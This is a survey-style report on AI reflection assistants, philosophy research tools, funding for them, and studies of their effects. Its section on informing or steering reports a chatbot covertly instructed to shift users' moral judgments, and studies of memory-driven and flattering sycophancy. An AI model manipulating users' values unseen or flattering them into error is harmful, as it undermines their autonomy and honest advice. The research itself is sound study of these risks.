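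Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces 24 builders chosen from hundreds of applicants. Several of their projects come close to reflection assistants. Mirai, for example, challenges users' assumptions with an AI version of their own voice, and Proposit prompts people to question themselves as they develop an argument. In 2026, the institute announced its largest group so far, with 80 projects. One is PAUSE, a chatbot that is meant to help people reflect on difficult questions and avoids giving a final verdict.

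Some earlier projects have lasted. Priori was still taking sign-ups in 2026. It shows users the choices hidden in an AI's answer, such as what to emphasise and which values to assume, and lets them change those choices. If the daughter asked for advice about her father, Priori might show her that the answer had put his safety ahead of his independence, and she could reverse that priority and see how the answer changed. Priori's builder has since accepted a fellowship at the institute and is working with the maker of Mirai on a study of how Priori affects autonomy.

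Thought Refractor, which turns a text into diagrams and comparisons to show the structure of its argument, is also still available. Its builder has started a company, Wondering, that uses the same method in a learning app. Campus, which adapted complex projects to a learner's level and asked questions as well as answering them, did not last as long. Its builder renamed it Whole Earth AI, wrote a retrospective and moved on to a new company. Cosmos Institute chose these projects as highlights from well over a hundred, so the typical grant has probably led to less.

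### What the funders want

FLF and Coefficient Giving mainly want to prevent catastrophes. FLF fears that leaders facing rapid change will misunderstand their situation or fail to coordinate, and it said its fellowship might be "decisive in averting existential risk". Coefficient Giving prioritized high-stakes decisions, although it expected only a minority of its projects to deal directly with catastrophic risks.

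FIRE and the Cosmos Institute give joint grants to protect free inquiry, and they worry about AI that quietly controls what people are allowed to see. The Cosmos Institute also worries about autonomy, specifically that people will let AI decide how they should live, even if its decisions are good.

If a minister in a crisis receives excellent advice from an AI and simply follows it, a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe could reasonably call that a success. Someone concerned with free inquiry would ask whether the minister could have found opposing evidence, and someone concerned with autonomy would be troubled that the minister had stopped exercising judgment. The tools that funders support reflect these different concerns. Coefficient Giving asked for fact-checkers and "arbitrators", which deliver verdicts, while the truth-seeking grants have gone to projects such as Bridge, a search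 engine for evidence and counter-claims that lets users judge for themselves.

### How much goes to reflection on values

The sums below are not strictly comparable, because some are payments and others are plans.

| Programme | Date | Total | Each recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts essay competition | 2024 | $25,000 paid | $500–7,000 |
| Manifund and Elicit hackathon | 2025 | $10,000 paid | A share among three winners |
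| FLF fellowship | July–October 2025 | Depends on the number of fellows | $25,000–50,000 |
| FLF case-study competition | 2026 | About $200,000 set aside | $5,000–50,000 |
| Coefficient Giving request | Closed February 2026 | $8–10 million planned, then reduced | $100,000–1 million |
| Cosmos Institute and FIRE grants | Latest round closed July 2026 | $1 million pool, including computing credits | Usually $1,000–10,000 |

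The two largest sums in the table were meant for forecasting, factual accuracy and the quality of reasoning. All three of FLF's test cases are questions of fact. The hackathon paid for a mixture of tools. The essay competition did deal with wisdom, but it paid for writing rather than tools.

Only the Cosmos Institute has regularly paid for tools that help people examine their own values, and these are a small part of what it funds. Judging by one-line descriptions, about four of the 80 projects in its largest group clearly fit. The four are PAUSE, two medical assistants that ask about a patient's values, and a private journal that combines a record of the user's AI use with nightly reflection. A more generous count would add a few projects such as Viva, a voice examiner that makes users defend their ideas. If each of the four received $10,000, the usual maximum, the total would be $40,000,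 less than half of the smallest grant Coefficient Giving expected to make.

Other funders in the area also favor forecasting. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* asks for open-source research assistants and automated forecasting, and includes Forethought's idea of testing models trained only on older text. The institute awards $4.5–5.5 million a year across these and other fields. EA Funds, a grantmaker that replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund in mid-2026, lists forecasting as a supporting field behind AI safety and governance. EA Funds is betting that much more philanthropic money will arrive soon. If it does, more may reach reflection tools, but the new fund's stated priorities don't set any aside for them.

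The imbalance probably exists because a grantmaker can check a forecasting system's record a year later, but not whether a journaling tool made someone wiser. People can already use an ordinary chatbot for reflection, and a prototype now costs very little to build, so the small sums don't prove that reflection is neglected. Testing a prototype costs more. A study that paid 400 people $10 for each of five sessions would spend $20,000 on participants alone, twice the usual maximum for a Cosmos grant.

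## How does a reflection assistant work?

Anyone can make a crude reflection assistant by telling a chatbot to ask questions and withhold advice. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, called "reflection scaffolding", that would act as a patient coach who knows the user well and helps them decide in ways they will still endorse later. The plan is rough, but other groups have built and tested several of its parts.

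### Reflection scaffolding

The coach needs a model of its user, which Forethought calls a psychological map. The coach starts this map on first use and keeps revising it, drawing on conversations and perhaps on journals, voice notes, a calendar, or video that shows how the person reacts to certain topics. The map holds guesses as well as facts. For the woman deciding about her father, it might include the fact that she has a brother and a guess that she agrees to things when she feels guilty.

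*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler user model to choose the next question. The user first works alone, writing down their thoughts. A language model sorts these into internal thoughts (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints, other people) and experiential ones (past events), and counts the details supporting each thought. Each category's score is the number of thoughts in it plus the number of supporting details.

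Suppose the daughter writes three external thoughts, about fees, distance and the stairs, with two details between them. She adds one internal thought, that she feels guilty, without elaborating. The external category scores 5, internal 1 and experiential 0. The assistant can then either explore the emptiest category, perhaps by asking what she has seen of care homes before, or return to an undeveloped thought, perhaps by asking why she feels guilty. It chooses between the two at random, with a set probability of exploring, and becomes less likely to return to thoughts that drew short answers.

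Tarvirdians and colleagues tried this on 128 people facing a big life decision. Half used the assistant, and half used the same language model with plain instructions to broaden and deepen the user's reflection. In the first group, 72% agreed that the questions helped them bring together "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% in the second. The plain version also drew people towards analytical language, whatever style they had started with. But the two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions helped them elaborate, and people who began with very emotional language used much less of it with either assistant. The researchers measured language style by counting words, and they didn't check whether anyone made better decisions afterwards.

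The coach and the user also agree on aims. For example, the daughter might want help with separating what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want, but not with being a better sister.

In the conversation that follows, the coach keeps most of its reasoning hidden and lets the user do most of the talking. Now and then it asks a question, repeats something the user has said, or pushes back. For example, if the user says that her whole family agrees, the coach can mention her brother as a possible exception.

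To follow up, the coach and the person design small experiments, such as a two-week trial stay in the home, and arrange to discuss the results. Finally, the coach should recognise a mental-health crisis and refer the person to expert help. Forethought left crisis care out of the design so that the tool would not have to be good enough to provide it.

### Guardian angels and deep briefings

A reflection coach is used only when someone wants to reflect, while Forethought's "guardian angel" runs all the time on top of a person's email, documents and phone. It takes in context such as what they are typing, who will receive it and what they have already promised. One set of detectors looks for common mistakes, including legal, financial and interpersonal ones. Another looks for signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry, in which people choose badly.

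How the tool responds depends on how serious the problem seems. It may do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question, or give an explicit warning with its reasons. If the user has opted in, it may also alert someone they trust. For example, if the daughter is writing to her brother at midnight and types that he has never lifted a finger, a small mark appears beside the sentence. If she opens it, the tool offers a calmer wording or suggests holding the message until morning.

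"Deep briefing" deals with missing information. The system asks the user about the decision, reads whatever private material the user allows, and looks at precedents, the people involved and the weak points of each option. It then writes a short brief with a confidence level for each point. The daughter could expand the section on fees, or rerun the brief assuming her father will need nursing care within two years. Forethought expects difficulties because much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words, and because language models do worse in less standard situations.

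### What chatbots already do

Chatbots already perform several of these functions. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when someone asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. Pulse, a feature OpenAI introduced the following month, does research overnight using the user's past chats and, if they agree, their email and calendar. The next day it may suggest steps towards a long-term goal. Pulse therefore does some of the context gathering in a briefing and some of the coach's follow-up.

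OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version of the crisis module. An adult user can name one person to alert. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person, and trained staff review the case before any alert goes out.

Chatbots are weaker at questioning how a person has framed a decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on four invented requests for advice. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results, and mentions that the company has a better safety culture than its rivals. The chatbots mostly produced detailed strategic analysis. They rarely asked whether one person should be making this decision, or pointed out that most chief executives would like to believe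 their own company has the better safety culture. The work took one researcher a couple of days, and newer models may do better.

The guardian angel is furthest from an ordinary chatbot, because it has to act inside other programs without being asked. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a loosely related tool, a browser extension that has a second AI check each chatbot reply and flag problems such as flattery or overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 users said they were more aware of possible harms, but there was no clear change in how they behaved. The extension's task is also easier than a guardian angel's, since it looks for faults in a chatbot's text and doesn't have to predict what its user will regret.

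### CONSIDER

A coach that helps people think from their own values may leave those values unchallenged. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe CONSIDER, a prototype that challenges people's values. They built it at Oxford, with support from the Cosmos Institute and FIRE, for disputes such as abortion, immigration and war. People's views on these subjects are often part of their identity, and many avoid discussing them because arguing hurts them socially.

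CONSIDER aims at "value clarification", which means helping users understand what they are committed to and where the other side disagrees. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take this aim from John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view is worth hearing because it may be right, or partly right, and because even a wrong one makes people understand their own position better. CONSIDER does not try to bring people closer together, because coherent moral outlooks can support both sides of disputes such as immigration, and there may be no reasonable middle to move to. Also, someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered or may just have got tired.

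The program works in five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what they believe, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A second agent turns the summary into a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments it will not give up, specific claims, and a main reason for rejecting the user's view.
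4. A third agent argues from that profile. It also asks the user to clarify their reasoning, and tries to find out whether the two sides differ over facts or over values.
5. Other models analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, pick out the moral considerations that mattered most, and assess the user's "epistemic humility".

The third stage is the cleverest part of the design because writing the profile down first gives the opponent a position of its own. A chatbot that improvises an opponent tends to borrow the user's wording and may end up either giving in or just saying the reverse. The fifth stage fits the aim less well. Someone who finishes with a clearer view and holds it as firmly as ever has done what Mill hoped for, but could get a poor mark for humility.

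Hohnen-Ford and colleagues name seven risks. Users may come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, or let it form their moral beliefs for them. The opponents may all come from a narrow range of outlooks. Disagreement may harden people's views, turn into a contest to win, or cause distress. Such a tool may also encourage people to treat a social problem as a technical one. The confirmation step partly guards against the tool forming users' beliefs, but a user who confirms a well-written summary may still adopt its vocabulary. CONSIDER also has technical limits. Its agents are all versions of Llama 3 controlled only by written instructions, and none can search for evidence to check a factual claim.

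Sixteen experts tried the prototype at a seminar in February 2026, and their discussion produced the list of risks. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues had not tested it with ordinary users when they published in May, so we don't know whether it clarifies anyone's values.

### A worked conversation

The following invented exchange of eight turns shows how a reflection assistant might handle a moral choice. A care home has offered a room to a woman's father. She thinks he would refuse to move permanently but would agree to stay for two weeks.

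She begins by saying that she will tell him the stay is for two weeks and let him realise gradually that it is permanent, because the truth would only frighten him.

The assistant first helps the user separate facts from assumptions. For example, if a user says a relative would refuse to move into a care home, it might ask, "You told me he wouldn't look round a home last spring. Do you know he would refuse now, or is that a guess?"

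She admits that it is a guess, because that was before the second fall and nobody has asked him since. But she still thinks it is right to lie to someone to spare them fear, and she has now stated this as a principle.

In the fourth turn, the assistant tests it on a new case by asking, "Suppose your doctor found something serious, and your brother persuaded her to keep it from you so you wouldn't be frightened. Would that be right?"

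She says no, because she would want to know while she could still do something. In this fifth turn, she revises the principle. Her father can still do something about where he lives, so perhaps she should tell him.

If the assistant stopped here, it would simply have talked her out of her plan, so it raises the strongest objection to her current view. "Someone might say that you are protecting your own conscience. If he says no and falls again, he is the one who suffers for your honesty. Two good weeks might persuade him when no argument would. What would you say to that?"

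She thinks about it and, in this seventh turn, reveals what is troubling her. A real trial would give him the same two weeks without the lie, but he would have to be free to go home at the end, and she isn't sure she could bear that.

The assistant leaves the decision to her: "Then a lot depends on whether you could accept him going home. That's for the two of you to settle. Would you like to talk again once you've asked him?"

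The assistant has influenced the user, mainly through the case about the doctor, even though it has given no verdict. It could instead have asked about a man who tells his mother that her husband is at work, because she has dementia and keeps asking for him, though he is dead. The user might then have kept to her original plan.

### Informing or steering

An assistant that says little can still control a conversation, because each question it asks sets the next topic. Counsellors reduce this effect by reflecting, which means restating what the client seems to have meant. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that relies heavily on reflection. The models were wordy, and did worst on the ratio of reflections to questions. They replied to fixed client statements, so the test doesn't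 show how they would manage a whole conversation.

Designers have to decide how openly a reflection assistant shows its opinions. Forethought proposes that an AI should state a disagreement directly, give its reason and move on, and that it should label any consideration the user didn't ask about. In one sample answer, an executive asks how to divide computing power between teams. The AI recommends more for safety research and admits that it is partly thinking of the benefit to society, not only the company's priorities, so the executive can discount the advice.

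Users have no such chance when the assistant's aims are hidden. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the wrongness of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. Where it pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the cause. Participants found the chatbot about as convincing as a neutral one and no less likeable, which is indirect evidence that they didn't notice its aim.

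It also matters whether the user or the AI reasons first. A project described in Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* compared an AI that recommends investments with one that asks for the user's reasoning and then comments on it. The 21 participants spread their money more widely with the AI that asked for their reasoning, and felt that it supported their thinking better. But it took more effort to use, and the AI that made recommendations gave them more new ideas.

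Memory can make an assistant more sycophantic. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of an earlier chat in which a user had defended a mistaken moral view. They then asked about a case that the models had judged correctly without the record. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's error 5.7% of the time when given the full transcript, and 41.2% of the time when given notes made by a commercial memory system. The notes averaged only 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. They kept what the user believed but left out the context that might have corrected it. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation too reduced the problem.

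Those chats were artificial. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that the effect varies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a memory profile of the user, its personal advice became 45% more likely to side with them, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. For the daughter, the danger is that the assistant stores "believes kind lies are justified" without recording that she changed her mind five minutes later.

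Guardian angels depend most on good timing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more when the warnings interrupted a task. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied 16 writers for a week. The writers set up their own AI partners and chose when these should step in, but still often ignored them to keep their flow. They were less bothered by them when the cues were visually light and the wording didn't tell them what to do. In Microsoft's trials with 15 professionals, an AI that interrupted meetings to ask about the meeting's purpose was effective but socially awkward.

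The best-received tool, which also interrupted least, was the tutor in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026). It checked learners' work repeatedly but sent no message after 96% of its checks. Learners who did get messages found them supportive. But the tutor sent them when it detected evidence of a mathematical error, and a reflection assistant may have no error to detect when someone writes, for example, a harsh email to a brother.

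The last choice is whose goals the tool serves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who read flattering replies in test scenarios were more convinced they were right, less inclined to repair the relationship, and more likely to want to use the AI again. A company that judged its coach by return visits would reward flattery. Forethought would judge a tool by what users say later, after careful reflection. This is better, but it could miss a tool that changes users' values, because those users may then sincerely approve of it. The shifts that Teng and colleagues produced were still present after two weeks.

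### Privacy and paternalism

A psychological map would be valuable to an advertiser, a blackmailer or an abusive partner. Forethought proposes encrypting it and storing it on the user's own device, and keeping the guardian angel's data there too where possible. This is feasible for simple tools. Tarvirdians and colleagues ran their assistant on a fairly small model on the university's own servers, so nobody's reflections went to an outside company. But the most capable models mostly run on their makers' computers, so a user may have to choose between privacy and an assistant that asks better questions.

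Commercial products rely more on consent. OpenAI leaves Pulse's access to email and calendars off by default, but ChatGPT can read both in the background once a user turns it on. Alerts to a trusted contact leave out the transcript. The daughter can consent for herself, but the records would also include her father's falls and her brother's failings, and neither of them has agreed to that. Deleting the map might not help much if the conversations remained. Jain and colleagues cite research in which models inferred personality traits from chats of just 15 turns.

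A guardian angel can understandably seem paternalistic. In *Forethought on AI for wisdom*, an online discussion of the sketches, one reader calls the idea "AI nag-ware" and prefers to consult their own conscience and people they trust. Forethought suggests presenting the tool as a way of "catching silly mistakes" instead of as an improvement to human judgment. That might win over some users, but it doesn't answer the objection.

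Forethought proposes that a reflection assistant should work from values the user has stated and leave the choice to them. It calls tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels". Elangovan and colleagues apply a similar idea in their extension, which never blocks a message and lets users pause it or make it less sensitive.

Withholding advice can be paternalistic too. Ten participants in the *Reflecti-Mate* study either complained that the assistant only asked questions or said they had expected advice. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting people switch between questions and advice, but warn that advice given too early could weaken a person's control over an important decision.

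The hot-state detector is harder to defend because it is used to judge whether a person is currently fit to decide. The daughter may have told the tool on a calm afternoon to stop her from sending angry messages. At midnight she may be angry because her brother has left everything to her, and this may be the first time she has managed to say so. The detector can register the hour and her tone, but it can't determine whether she is right about her brother.

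## What can AI do for a philosopher's research?

A reflection assistant works mostly with what its user already thinks. A philosopher writing a paper also has to know what other people have argued, anticipate their objections, and make sure her own claims are consistent. AI can help with each of these tasks, but it is much easier to check whether a paper it cites exists than whether an objection it raises is good.

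### Searching the literature

Suppose an ethicist needs to catch up on a debate about when people should believe what others tell them. There may be no encyclopedia article on her exact question, and a general chatbot may cite papers that don't exist. Himmelreich and Meyer introduced PhilLit, a tool for this situation, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (February 2026). PhilLit is free, but it runs on Anthropic's Claude, which costs people without a subscription about $9 to $13 per review.

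The user types a topic or question into PhilLit. One AI agent divides it into areas, and others search for work on each in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the index PhilPapers, the book reviews in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and four general research databases. A further agent plans an overview and another writes it. PhilLit also checks every bibliographic detail against database records and deletes any that it can't confirm, so a reference may lack a volume number but shouldn't contain an invented one. The finished overview is 3,000 to 4,000 words long, is organised by debates and positions, and comes with an annotated bibliography.

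These checks cover the reference, not what the overview says about the paper. If PhilLit cited a real paper attacking a theory as a defence of it, the reference would still pass every check. Gallant Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, acknowledges this limit in its similar tool, the *literature review toolkit*. The toolkit's scripts stop the review when a citation fails a check, but they check only facts, and an AI agent writes the summaries from abstracts alone.

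Vagueness is another common fault. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares several versions of one review. The "push button" version, for which Claude 4 chose the papers and wrote the text, seemed competent at first, but a closer look showed that it discussed the readings too generally. A second version had the same fault even though people had chosen the papers. Such vagueness matters a great deal in philosophy, where two papers may disagree about a single premise.

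Himmelreich and Meyer said they didn't know how good PhilLit's reviews were. They announced two studies in which philosophers would judge reviews for accuracy, coverage and usefulness. In the first, the philosophers would run PhilLit on topics they already knew well. That is a sensible test because only an expert is likely to notice a missing paper, and the people who most need the tool are not experts in the area they are searching.

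The announcement appeared on a philosophy news blog and drew 75 comments. One reader had ChatGPT read the post and predict the comments before reading them. According to Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*, it predicted both curiosity and doubts about reliability and bias. Some commenters did raise such points. One worried that the tool would favour prestigious work even more than philosophers already do, and another asked whether it could read papers behind paywalls.

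But much of the argument was about whether a philosopher should want such a tool. One commenter asked whether a novelist would want AI to read novels for them. David Wallace replied that a cancer researcher would gladly accept the equivalent help, and that the answer depends on whether philosophy is meant to improve the philosopher or to increase what people collectively understand. Another commenter thought this was a false choice, because understanding philosophy takes intellectual virtues that people acquire only by practising it. Others worried that philosophers would lose skills, or expected authors to cite even more papers they hadn't read. Himmelreich replied that he had been reading more since he started using the tool. Richard Chappell, who tried it straight away, said he would happily hand over the searching to have more time for the parts of philosophy he enjoys.

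PhilLit describes a debate in prose, but AI can also help draw one. For *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning entry to the 2024 essay competition, Noichl collected 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and used language models to extract the positions they discussed. The first model picked out candidate phrases, many of them poor, such as "moderate defense". GPT-4o then went through each paper using these candidates as a guide. For every position, it recorded a name, a definition drawn from the text, a score from −1 (the author argues against it) to 1 (the author argues for it), and the passage that showed the author's stance. This produced 6,059 distinct positions.

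To make the map, Noichl linked papers with similar content, separately linked papers that took similar stances, and combined the two sets of links. For example, two papers might score 0.9 and −0.9 on the Chinese room argument, which holds that a computer could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Their shared subject would put them in the same region of the map, and their opposite stances would put them in different clusters there. Noichl's map did show neighbouring clusters for and against the argument.

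Noichl's main evidence that the method works is that the map looks sensible to someone who knows the field, but it could look sensible even with hundreds of wrong scores. Philosophers often spend pages making the best case for a view before they reject it, and a model could easily mistake that case for an endorsement. The system stores the relevant passage, so a reader can at least check any score that looks odd. There are also suspiciously many positions, almost six distinct ones per paper, which may mean that the models often counted the same view separately under different names. This was a pilot with a 2024 model, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

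### Raising objections

A philosopher can also give a chatbot her draft and ask for the strongest objections, but she has to decide which of them matter. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) rates objections partly on centrality (how important the point under attack is to the position) and strength (how well the attack succeeds). Suppose she defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. One objection is that the theory runs into trouble if the amounts of well-being are infinite. This objection is easy to make strong, but it isn't very central. A case in which it seems wrong to kill one person to save five is more central, because it challenges the idea that only consequences matter. But it works only on readers who share the intuition.

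For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues interviewed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy students and scholars once a year from 2023 to 2025. Either two or four had dropped out by the end (the paper's text and table give different numbers). In 2023 most were hostile to AI, and one called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most had accepted AI as an assistant for jobs such as sorting out how different philosophers define the sublime. In 2025 they knew AI better but had become more doubtful that it could think philosophically at all.

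The participants thought the AI was good at spotting formal fallacies but poor at responding to challenges. When one participant attacked its argument for free will, it repeated its earlier points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Another participant found the AI most stimulating when it made a mistake or an odd association.

Each year the participants also rated answers to philosophical questions without knowing whether AI or one of 11 philosophers with doctorates had written them. On a five-point scale, the AI's average rose from 2.85 to 3.75 and then 4.35, while the philosophers' rose from 3.45 to 3.82 and then 3.91. In the last year the AI also scored higher on originality (3.8 to 3.6), although participants had said in interviews that AI could not be original.

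Meng and colleagues suggest that the rating scheme missed things philosophers value, such as the courage to question a premise. A simpler explanation is that participants rated single answers, while some of their sharpest complaints were about what happened when they argued with the model. Each philosopher also answered only one question a year, and may not have tried very hard. The study is small and reports no significance tests. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

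*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested models on a classic kind of objection, the counterexample. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample to a simple definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun", another copy repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. The first counterexample to this definition was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and all the judges accepted it. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five human judges said this isn't a game, but Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, appealing to developmental psychologists and ordinary usage.

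Human judges accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples on average, while Opus 4.5, which had written them, accepted 60%. The judges often disagreed with one another, so the 32% is a rough figure. But in 96 of the 108 cases where a judge and Opus disagreed, the judge rejected the counterexample and Opus accepted it. A philosopher who asks a model to filter its own objections should therefore expect many bad ones to get through.

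Repeating the cycle didn't help much either. In longer runs of 50 rounds with a mix of three models from different companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, which means many later repairs fixed problems that didn't exist. Most of the benefit probably comes from the first round or two.

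Newer models judge objections better than older ones. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree with each other, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models were still well below that. Claude Fable 5 got 98% on a companion test of decision theory, which uses multiple-choice questions with right answers.

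Scores on the combined index had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Emery Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the limit of the argument-rating test around mid-2027. Cooper personally rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with Cooper. It is also hard to get a quick opinion on an objection because, according to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a model has to rate the same criticism several times before the average settles.

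### When referees use AI in secret

Philosophers also get objections from referees, the experts whom a journal asks to assess a submitted paper. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) reports a complaint from a PhD student in the United States. One referee recommended rejecting the student's paper, and the other sent detailed, fairly positive comments and asked for substantial revisions. The journal rejected the paper. The student was grateful for both reports until someone remarked that the positive one sounded like AI. Detection software flagged it too, but such software is unreliable, and the evidence doesn't prove that AI wrote the report. The student was frustrated to have waited months for comments a chatbot could have supplied immediately.

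Publishers have different rules on how referees may use AI. Oxford Academic forbids them to upload any part of a manuscript to a generative AI tool. Elsevier forbids them to use AI to help assess a paper or to polish the wording of a report, though Taylor & Francis may allow the polishing. Daily Nous's two main reasons against using AI without permission are that the author hasn't agreed to the upload and that the editor asked for a particular person's judgment.

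One commenter argued that referees should use the most reliable method their journal permits, which will sometimes include AI. Brian Weatherson replied that a ban could still be the right policy even if AI would improve some reports, just as speed limits are sensible even though a few drivers could safely go faster. He added that referees allowed to double-check their work with AI might slip into letting it write the whole report.

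Another commenter had given Claude Opus 4.6 a 5,000-word draft whose main weakness was that it ignored a major body of literature. The model missed this, raised a couple of trivial worries, and judged the paper publishable after minor revisions. It also missed a gap in the argument that a colleague's feedback later exposed. The first commenter advised setting narrower tasks, such as listing the premises of one section and checking whether the conclusion follows. That seems reasonable, but it requires the philosopher to know roughly where the problem is. These are anecdotes about a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Still, *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites a controlled experiment (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) that found automatic review generators can be largely insensitive to faulty reasoning.

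Some conference organisers use AI reviews openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and a survey of authors and reviewers on whether the AI reviews were useful or harmful. A second model checked the reviews for problems, but it wasn't given the papers, so it couldn't check whether the reviews described them accurately.

### Checking consistency

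A model can pick out the claims in a text and translate them into logical notation. A program called a solver then tests whether the claims are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. The solver is very reliable for simple claims, so mistakes there mostly come from the translation.

Suppose two drivers both send text messages at the wheel. One of them hits and kills a child, and the other gets home safely. Many people would accept all three of these claims:

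1. People who act equally carelessly deserve equal blame.
2. The two drivers acted equally carelessly.
3. The driver who killed the child deserves more blame.

Let C(x, y) mean that x and y acted equally carelessly, and B(x, y) that they deserve equal blame. Let k be the driver who killed the child and h the driver who got home. With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the claims become:

1. For all x and y, C(x, y) → B(x, y)
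2. C(k, h)
3. ¬B(k, h)

The first claim applies to everyone, so for these two drivers, if C(k, h), then B(k, h). The second claim gives C(k, h), so B(k, h) follows, which contradicts the third claim. At least one of the three must be false. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck and disagree about the solution. Some give up the first claim and accept that bad luck can make a person more blameworthy. Others give up the third and say that people are only more upset with the driver who killed the child. The solver cannot determine which solution is right.

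Suppose the philosopher had written that the driver who killed the child "has more to answer for", and had explained two pages later that he owes the parents an apology. A model might still translate this as ¬B(k, h) and wrongly report the same contradiction. The correct translation needs a new symbol, A(x), meaning that x owes the parents an apology. The third claim then becomes "A(k) and ¬A(h)", and all three claims can be true, because the drivers can deserve equal blame even if only one owes an apology. Conversely, a model could miss a real contradiction if it gave "blame" and "fault" separate symbols when the philosopher used them for the same thing.

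Cooper and colleagues' 2025 dataset includes an example of a model misreading the form of a claim. One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

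Consistency also applies to degrees of belief. Someone who is 30% confident that fish are conscious can't consistently be 40% confident that fish are conscious and angling is wrong, because the second claim includes the first. One part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index puts such pairs of questions to separate copies of the same model. In August 2026, even the best models fell well short of perfect consistency. The test measures whether a model's own opinions fit together, not whether it can find a contradiction in someone else's paper, but the results are a reason to be careful about relying on a model's unaided verdict.

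Evidence on the translation step is harder to find. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations of AI moral reasoning measure a model's values, and far fewer measure whether it can reason from a moral principle to a verdict and lay out the steps. A philosopher can meanwhile ask for each formula next to the sentence it came from, and read the pairs before looking at the result.

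## Can AI write philosophy, and should journals publish it?

A philosopher who uses AI to search, raise objections or check for contradictions still writes the paper herself. AI can also write most of a paper, and a leading journal of moral and political philosophy published such a paper in the summer of 2026.

### Imitating Dennett

Earlier work tested whether a model could pass for a particular philosopher. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the writings of Daniel Dennett, who was known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

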